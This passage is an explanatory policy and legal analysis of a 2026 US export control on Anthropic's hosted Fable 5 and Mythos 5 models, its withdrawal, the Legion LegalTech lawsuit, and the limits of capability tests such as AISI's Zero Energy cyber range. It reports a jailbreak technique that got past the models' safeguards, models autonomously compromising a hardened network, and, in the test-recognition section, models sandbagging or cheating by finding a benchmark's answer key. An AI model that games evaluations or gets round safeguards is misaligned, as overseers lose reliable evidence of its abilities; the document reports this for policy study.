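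Anthropic's engineers arrived hoping to show that they had already solved the problem and were only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then gradually approved the result. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that a technical assessment affected a decision. It also means that the agencies examined the case for lifting the control more thoroughly than Commerce appears to have examined the case for imposing it.

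### June 26: Mythos 5 returns to approved users

Lutnick sent his second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and one of its co-founders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks". Lutnick wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

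The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. American organisations needed the exemption because many employ foreigners. Without it, a power company in Ohio, for example, would have had to deny its Canadian engineers access to the model.

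Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the assessment was mainly about the users. Officials could check a list of 100 organisations one by one, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable. The "appropriate safeguards" Lutnick wrote of probably included the choice of customers as well as the software.

The exemption did not cover Fable 5, even for Anthropic's own staff. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5, the less protected version of the model, without a licence, but needed one for Fable 5. The reported parts of the letter give no technical reason for this difference. Officials were probably still negotiating over Fable 5 and left everything about it for later.

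Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 without an order

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked it to start with a limited release. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved the partners.

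OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A week later the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with the government.

The accounts describe a request with no licence requirement behind it. The request restricted people whom export law could not, because a licence requirement applies to exports and to foreign persons, while OpenAI's limited release excluded everyone who was not on the list, including Americans in the United States. Because there was no order, officials did not have to make a finding about diversion, name a legal ground or publish a test result, and OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

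Formally, OpenAI could have refused. But when Rep. Ami Bera asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any company that doesn't follow the path set out in the executive order.

### June 30: the withdrawal

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

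The new classifier closed a gap in Fable, as officials had asked. But the requests it blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the classifier did little to reduce what a user could get from the company's products as a whole, and the gain in security may have been small.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and that its researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary includes no scores or description of the tests. According to the US official, however, CAISI rejected the first changes. Testers could easily have judged the safeguards very strong overall while also finding that Anthropic had not yet closed this particular gap.

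If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the June 12 letter is harder to explain as the result of a CAISI assessment, because CAISI described the safeguards as extraordinarily strong 18 days after Commerce had treated the same safeguards as inadequate. CAISI may have tested them thoroughly only after the letter, or officials may have decided that even a small gap was too much for a model with these abilities. The second position is defensible, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which a test cannot settle.

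In the third letter, Lutnick "formally withdrew" the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. These commitments concern the company's conduct and don't set a capability limit for future models or a share of attacks that their safeguards must stop.

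Anthropic announced more detailed promises of its own. For models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the testers. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Early access should let officials test a jailbreak more thoroughly before deciding how to respond.

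Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. The letter withdrew the controls, and Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted them on both models. The five senators also call the reversal a "full lifting". S&P Global describes it as partial, possibly because Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organisations while Anthropic worked with the government to give more organisations access, including partners abroad. Anthropic had never planned to offer Mythos 5 to the public.

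Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

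## Is access to a hosted AI model an export?

Commerce withdrew the June letter before any court had ruled on it, so its legality is still unsettled. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, servers in the United States generate a reply and send back text, but the model's weights don't move. Commerce could require a licence for this ordinary use only if something in the exchange was an export of an item or a release of technology.

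Access alone was probably not an export under the law as it stood in June 2026, although some of the model's answers may have been.

### The government's best case

Commerce can first argue that the law is broad, because ECRA and the EAR cover intangible technology and the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models". But according to Mayer Brown, that word dates back to at least 1996, so the drafters can't have had anything like Fable in mind.

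Congress also expected BIS to act by letter, since section 4817 gives "informing a person" as an example of an interim control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Congress appears to have accepted BIS's power to treat deemed exports as exports. Commerce might argue that if a conversation in Ohio can be an export to India, so can a conversation with a model in Virginia. That argument helps Commerce only if the conversation releases technology or source code, because ECRA's definition of a deemed export covers only those two.

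A better argument is that the answers themselves are technology. Rozenshtein raised this possibility three days after the letter. If a hacker abroad asks the model how to break into a certain type of router and gets instructions, useful information has left the country even though the weights have not.

Commerce can also argue that heavy use of a model gradually transfers it, because a foreign company could train its own model on Fable's replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way.

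### What does a user receive?

A Fable customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and a reply as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

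This objection is strong against the idea that access releases the model, but weaker against the distillation argument, because a company that distils a model does acquire some of its capabilities.

BIS leaves object code out of its deemed-export rule, although a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. According to the essay, if that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a hosted model one. If anything, the comparison is generous to Commerce, because someone with the object code has the whole program and a Fable user has only some of the model's answers.

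But the object-code exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. A company that emails the same object code to Toronto has exported software. The comparison is therefore more useful for foreign users in the United States than for users abroad. For users abroad, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler argument that it sent them no software.

Distillation may also be easier than recovering source code, and Anthropic's complaints about DeepSeek suggest that it is a real risk. But it takes an enormous number of answers, and it produces a different model with different weights. A rule against distillation could limit how many questions a customer may ask, or require providers to look for signs of distillation in how customers use the model. It would not need to restrict ordinary use, such as a lawyer in Montreal drafting a contract.

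### Could the answers be controlled technology?

The theory about answers avoids the problem of release, because the provider releases each answer to the user. The Commerce Control List might also cover some answers. ECCN 4E001 covers, among other things, technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs designed to get past a computer's defences. The entry makes an exception for reporting vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them. If Fable gave a user in Belarus a detailed guide to building such a program, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology.

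Very few answers are like that, so the theory supports controlling those answers rather than the whole service. As Harvard Law Review points out, the June letter instead imposed the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop. The essay adds that a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and BIS does not count potential access as a release.

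Commerce would reply that it had to block all foreign access as a precaution because the safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a justification of this kind. Whether the justification holds depends on what Amazon's technique could get the model to do, which officials could have tested. If the technique gave users access to serious attack tools, a temporary ban is at least understandable. If Anthropic is right that the technique only got the model to answer requests that were probably harmless, the ban stopped a great many lawful exchanges and few or no unlawful ones.

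### The advisory opinions

A company that is unsure how the EAR apply to it can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, as long as the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website. BIS's position had not changed by January 2026, five months before the letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

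The opinions are the best evidence against treating access as an export, because they come from the agency that writes the rules. But they fit an AI model imperfectly. An accounting program reorganizes figures that customers already have, while Fable can give customers information that they did not have before. Under the opinions' condition about transferring technology, some of the information in Fable's answers could count as an export even if access to the model does not.

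BIS can also change its position, since an advisory opinion is not a regulation. A court would normally expect an agency to acknowledge the change and explain it, especially if an industry had relied on the old position, but ECRA's limits on court review make that expectation hard to enforce. Even so, a private letter to one company was a poor way to announce the change, because if Commerce had abandoned the opinions, every other provider of online software needed to know.

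### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give Commerce the power that the June letter seems to assume it already had. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term covers cases where a foreign person uses a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

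This definition fits the programmer in Toronto almost exactly. It also fits a Canadian in Ohio who uses a server in Virginia, because it does not require anyone or anything to be abroad. Under the bill, the Secretary's section 4813(a)(15) power to send individual letters would also cover remote access. If the bill had been in force, the letter to Anthropic would have had a much stronger legal basis.

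The bill would also call for another judgement about capability, since the Secretary could hardly decide that use of a model poses a serious risk without some idea of what the model can do. But the bill does not require a test, name a testing agency or set a standard of evidence. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy, but the bill does not clearly require the same for a letter.

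Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgement that BIS needs more authority to reach remote access, and Rozenshtein draws a similar conclusion. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which supports the bill, likewise presents it as closing a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use online the advanced chips they are barred from acquiring physically. The bill is good evidence of how the House understood existing law, but it does not settle whether BIS already has this authority. The Senate has not passed it, and legislatures sometimes grant a power just to end an argument about whether an agency already has it.

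After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows no later step. In June, the bill's sponsor, Rep. Michael Lawler, proposed adding its text to the annual defence bill (Lawler (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). That amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor, because the list of floor amendments in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* has no entry for Lawler between Langworthy and Lee. If Congress does not pass the text in some form before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

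The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, which is much narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it applies to cloud infrastructure services, meaning rented computing power, used by governments, companies and people from countries such as China. It would cover a Chinese company that rents American chips over the internet. It probably would not cover a customer who only sends questions to Fable, and it would not cover a Canadian, whichever service they used.

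### How the November chip rule restricts remote use

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in, say, a Malaysian data centre. While the bill waited in the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this kind of remote use without calling it an export. Its November 2026 rule controls the shipment of chips to the data centre.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. BIS considers each application on its merits. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving the chips needs its own licence. If it already had such customers, it has 90 days from the rule's effective date to get the licence. BIS exempted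 commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

A chip sent abroad is clearly an item that has left the country. If a Malaysian data centre holding that chip later takes on a Chinese customer, BIS can treat the change as a new transfer of the chip. This approach does not work for a model on a server in Virginia, because nothing has left the United States. It could work if Anthropic kept a copy of Fable's weights in Singapore, because BIS could require a licence to send the weights there and set conditions on who could use that copy.

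BIS may have written the rule this way because it still doubted in November whether it could control remote access directly. But the data centres belong to foreign companies that need American chips, so the supply of chips would be the obvious thing to control even if BIS had wider powers.

### Did the June letter fit the powers it cited?

Even if access were an export, Commerce would still have to show that the two provisions in its letter covered what it did.

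The first, section 744.22(b), concerns military intelligence in ten named countries, while the letter covered foreign persons everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing an unacceptable risk, but does not accept that this explains why the letter applied worldwide. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

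Commerce can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a requirement limited to customers in the ten countries would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account in Canada under a false name. But the provision refers to "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and it is hard to see how every transaction with every foreign person could be specific. The risk of evasion also does little to justify the restriction on Anthropic's own staff, since the company knows who its German engineers are and nobody has published a reason to think that they would pass the model to Russian military intelligence.

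Section 4812 of ECRA contains a different power that fits the stated worry better. It allows controls on Americans' activities that relate to foreign military intelligence services, and providing a service is an activity even if no item moves. Commerce could perhaps have used that power to forbid Anthropic from serving Russian military intelligence, but it could not have used it to cut off the programmer in Toronto.

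The letter's other ground was an interim control under section 4817. Commerce has not shown that the interagency process had identified the models, or the kind of technology they belong to, before the letter went out. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick pressed this point, but they mistakenly cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the public notice and comment requirement, which is in section 4817(a)(2)(C). The paragraph they cited requires Commerce to consider the countries to which exports are already restricted, and the potential end uses and end users, when it decides how strict a control should be.

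The mistake doesn't weaken their question. The paragraph they cited might even help their case, because a requirement that applies equally to a hospital in Toronto and a military unit in Moscow suggests Commerce gave little thought to end users.

Sanctions law covers services more readily than ECRA does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Commerce might cite them as a model, but they rest on a different statute, which lets the president control "transactions" and not only exports. Unlike ECRA, that statute is also limited by the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

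### Is a model "published" if anyone can subscribe?

The EAR do not apply to published technology and software. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion, in section 734.7, because Fable was widely available.

The argument is weak by itself. Anthropic let the public use Fable but did not give out copies, and software that nobody outside the company can copy is not published in any ordinary sense. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, because only invited organisations could use it.

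But the argument creates a dilemma for Commerce. If access does not transfer the model to the user, the model was not exported. If it does, Anthropic was transferring Fable to almost anyone who signed up, which begins to look like publication. Commerce could reasonably reply that publication means letting people pass the model on freely, and that subscribers had no copy to pass on. But that reply amounts to admitting that subscribers never received the model.

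The exclusion can also cover individual answers. An answer that repeats a hacking technique from a public textbook needs no licence, however alarming it looks, because the information is already published. Anthropic said that the flaws described in Amazon's report were already known. If "known" means published, Fable's descriptions of those flaws were probably outside the EAR, but new code for exploiting one of them might not have been.

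### The First Amendment

American courts have treated export controls on software as a free speech issue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Lawyers disagree about whether model weights deserve the same First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they do not, since weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*,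 also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It argues that if ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle, that opinion is not a message from anyone at OpenAI, but that a law on AI outputs could still raise a free speech problem.

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the status of weights is largely irrelevant here. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting access through an API (the connection that lets a customer's software use a model) would be a prior restraint. A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they communicate, and courts are very suspicious of such rules.

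Under a licence requirement for access, the government decides in advance who may ask the model anything, even about history or medicine. The government would answer a First Amendment challenge by saying that it was regulating a dangerous tool and that any effect on speech was incidental. It would add that foreign citizens abroad generally can't invoke the First Amendment, so a challenger would need to show that the order interfered with an American's speech or reading. Americans did lose access in June, but the letter did not forbid them to use the models, and the government could blame the loss on Anthropic's inability to separate them from other users.

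By October the debate had moved towards how to design a licensing system. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without these protections if it later decided that weights are speech.

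The Supreme Court described protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to rule promptly, and the government must carry the burden of proof. The June control would have met none of these requirements. The reported parts of the letter set no deadline for lifting the requirement and provide no way to seek a court ruling. An application under section 744.22 starts from a presumption of denial, which puts the burden on the company.

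### What can a court review?

Companies usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn it as arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored important evidence. ECRA exempts export controls from those provisions. If Commerce relied on a badly designed test, or on no test at all, Anthropic would have found it very hard to get a judge to review the mistake.

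A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Whether access is an export is a question about those powers, so it has a better chance of reaching a judge than a complaint about the quality of CAISI's testing. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed, and described them as suited to cases where the agency acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition. Harvard Law Review calls the legal backing for the June order "novel and uncertain", but a judge could agree and still let the order stand.

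Some export decisions can still be challenged in court, however. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would get licences to sell H20 chips to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this arrangement is illegal and that companies and states can sue to stop it. The companies most affected may not want to sue, since they will need more licences from the same officials. In June, Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department, and the lawsuit came from one of Anthropic's customers.

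### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it.

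According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeded ECRA and other laws. Its best argument is that a reply from a hosted model is not a release of technology under ECRA or the EAR. Legion's argument that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials" looks weaker, because the Berman Amendment exempts such materials from the sanctions statute, and Commerce relied on ECRA.

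Legion has a good reply if the government objects that the letter bound Anthropic, not Legion, and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. The letter covered Legion's Canadian developers directly, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to cut off only the users the letter covered. Lutnick also wanted a complete shutdown, according to Axios's account of his call with Amodei.

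A week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the control. The current status of the case is unclear. The withdrawal gave the government a strong reason to ask for a dismissal, because courts do not normally rule on an order that no longer exists. But it did not end the case automatically, because a defendant that stops doing something after being sued usually has to show that it will not start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because it had not shown that it wouldn't put him back.

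Lutnick's withdrawal letter would make that hard to show here, since he expressly kept the option to reimpose the requirement on Anthropic. Legion could also argue that an 18-day control will always end before a court can rule on it. But Legion no longer needed an emergency injunction after Fable came back on July 1, and a small company may not want to pay for a long case about a product it can use again.

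## How reliably can tests show that a model crosses a threshold?

Even if Congress gave Commerce clear power over hosted models, officials would still have to decide which models to control. If they wanted to control models that are dangerously good at hacking, they would need a test and a cut-off.

A test for a legal threshold needs a defined task, such as breaking into a particular network with particular tools, and a pass mark, such as five successes in ten attempts. Other testers who run it on the same model should get about the same result. However accurate the test is, the results also have to arrive before the model is released.

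Computer chips meet these requirements easily. Since 2023 BIS has controlled advanced chips largely by their total processing performance. An exporter calculates this by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992, which is over the main limit of 4,800. Anyone can get the same answer from the data sheet without testing the chip.

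No similar calculation exists for a model's abilities, so someone has to test them by giving the model tasks and observing the results. Developers can count the operations used to train a model, but that count is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published the results of its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI planted none in Zero Energy because it wanted to know whether models could get through a network that experts had tried to secure.

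The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate systems for office staff, network managers and researchers, with encrypted or signed traffic between machines and software that watches each computer for attacks. The model started on a computer with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no account there. Without giving any hints, AISI told it to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password and so gain control of the research division's Windows machines.

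| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

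This is strong evidence that the two models can do skilled attack work alone, but weaker evidence of what they would do to a real company, mainly because no person or AI system responded to alarms from the automatic monitoring software. In 15 hours, a good security team might well notice strange traffic and disconnect the machine it came from.

Not every organisation has a good security team. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that testers from the US cyber defence agency CISA got into two organisations in simulated attacks. One, a water facility, quickly isolated the testers and shut the attack down. The other, a government organisation, failed to act on its security alerts. Zero Energy is probably too easy a target to represent the water facility, but it may fairly represent the government organisation.

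The models also had better access than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore show what the models can do from something like an insider's position, but not whether they could have reached that position by themselves.

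That matters less than it may seem, because human attackers often begin with a stolen password, and real companies misconfigure their routers too. The mistake also does little to explain the gap between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though it probably had the same advantage.

AISI listed other differences from a real network, some of which make the test easier and some harder. It turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, which helps a model whose goal is to steal a login. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 or later. But the network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers look for. AISI also thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

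If Zero Energy were used as a legal threshold, the task would be clear and the result would come quickly. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13, which would fit within the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 asks for. Someone would still have to choose a pass mark, and other testers would need a copy of the network to check the result.

### Tools, time and money

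If Commerce adopted Zero Energy as its test and limited each run to 10 million tokens to save money, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably score zero, even though it solved the network every time without that limit. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, and even its $50 run would have used about 22 million at roughly the same price per token.

A limit of 10 million tokens is realistic. On an earlier network, AISI ran several older models more often with that limit than with a limit of 100 million.

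*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such limits matter by running up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including two on hacking. The models could use far more tokens than testers usually allow and could submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially on the hacking tasks and several others. Newer models reached higher scores when they had a large token budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate the newest models' capabilities the most. If a legal threshold relied on such a test, it would most understate the capabilities of the models that officials are most worried about.

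McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. A regulator could do that too, but a threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, so the rule would have to specify one budget. It would make sense to start with what the feared attacker could afford, which for a foreign intelligence service would be more than $168.

Failures are also hard to interpret. AISI's tests can't show whether a model failed because it was bad at hacking or because it lost track of its plan during a long attack, according to The Decoder. A human accomplice could fix the second problem by writing the plan down.

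Chance also affects test results. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the pass mark were five out of ten, it would have failed. But a model that succeeds half the time on average will score three or lower in about one of every six sets of ten attempts. More runs would reduce this error. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 at the median price, which is trivial for a government, though the staff who prepare and check the runs cost more.

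Different testers can also reach results that are hard to reconcile. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the model that solved Zero Energy in all its completed runs. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium", 39% of the "Hard" and none of the "Elite". Regulators would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can beat a hardened target, depending on whether they relied on AISI's result or Irregular's "Elite" challenges.

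Both results are probably accurate, because the targets were different. But Irregular's figures also show that a label such as "hard" can be a poor guide to how a model performs. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from 14% on Easy to 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. A rule that controlled any model able to solve "hard" tasks would depend heavily on who had sorted the tasks.

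### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, so its test results may not show what it will do when others use it. It could hold back and seem weaker than it is, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could cheat. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then found the answer key. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of its behaviour.

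Models can recognise tests more often than they mention it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each company's line of closed models, the newest did best.

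But the models in that study answered a direct question, so it doesn't show that they consider whether they are being tested without being asked, or that they change their behaviour when they recognise a test. There is some evidence that their behaviour often doesn't change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. The paper also cites an outside evaluator who refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

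A hacking test is less exposed to this problem than an alignment test, at least when the model passes. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't obtain an administrator's password data without finding some method that works. The tester has to check that the method was a real attack and not a shortcut, such as reading an answer key or going through a badly configured router. A failure is much weaker evidence, so a regulator should be slow to treat it as proof that a model is safe.

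### Tests wear out

Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a public set of hacking exercises, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another public test. Once several models get full marks on a test, it can't show which is the most capable or how far their abilities exceed what it measures.

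AISI's own tests have quickly become too easy for new models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, after Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing the whole attack. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

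When many models can finish a test, that is a bigger problem for researchers who want to rank models than for a regulator that only needs a threshold. If finishing The Last Ones showed that a model was dangerous, it would still show that after ten models had finished it. But the network in that test is weakly defended, and few people would now choose finishing it as the threshold. A regulator that wanted a higher threshold would need a harder test. Building one could take five months, and amending the regulations could take longer. By then the leading models might have passed the new test too.

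Secret tasks, like those in the NSA's benchmark, should wear out more slowly, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

### A result applies to one version

Developers keep changing their models, sometimes without changing the name. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the hacking test The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If export controls applied to any model that completed the test at least five times in ten, they would cover only the newer version.

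That difference alone could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no previous model had solved it. Together, the results suggest a real improvement.

A rule could require a new test whenever the developer changes the weights. It would be harder to write a rule for when someone else publishes a program that makes the same weights more useful to hackers. The regulator would probably have to repeat its tests periodically and accept that some results will be out of date.

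### Safeguards and Anthropic's four criteria

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. Such a test suits an export control on model weights but is not enough for a control on a hosted product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would get the same score on this kind of test, although the public could get much less hacking help from Fable 5.

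Officials would therefore also have to test the safeguards and judge how serious each successful jailbreak is. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one successful jailbreak counted as failure, every model would fail sooner or later.

After Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scoring system for this purpose, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

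1. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
2. *Breadth* is how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
3. *Ease of weaponisation* is how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A trick that works with a single prompt scores high, and one that needs an expert and many retries scores low.
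4. *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could get hold of the technique. It scores highest if the technique is already online.

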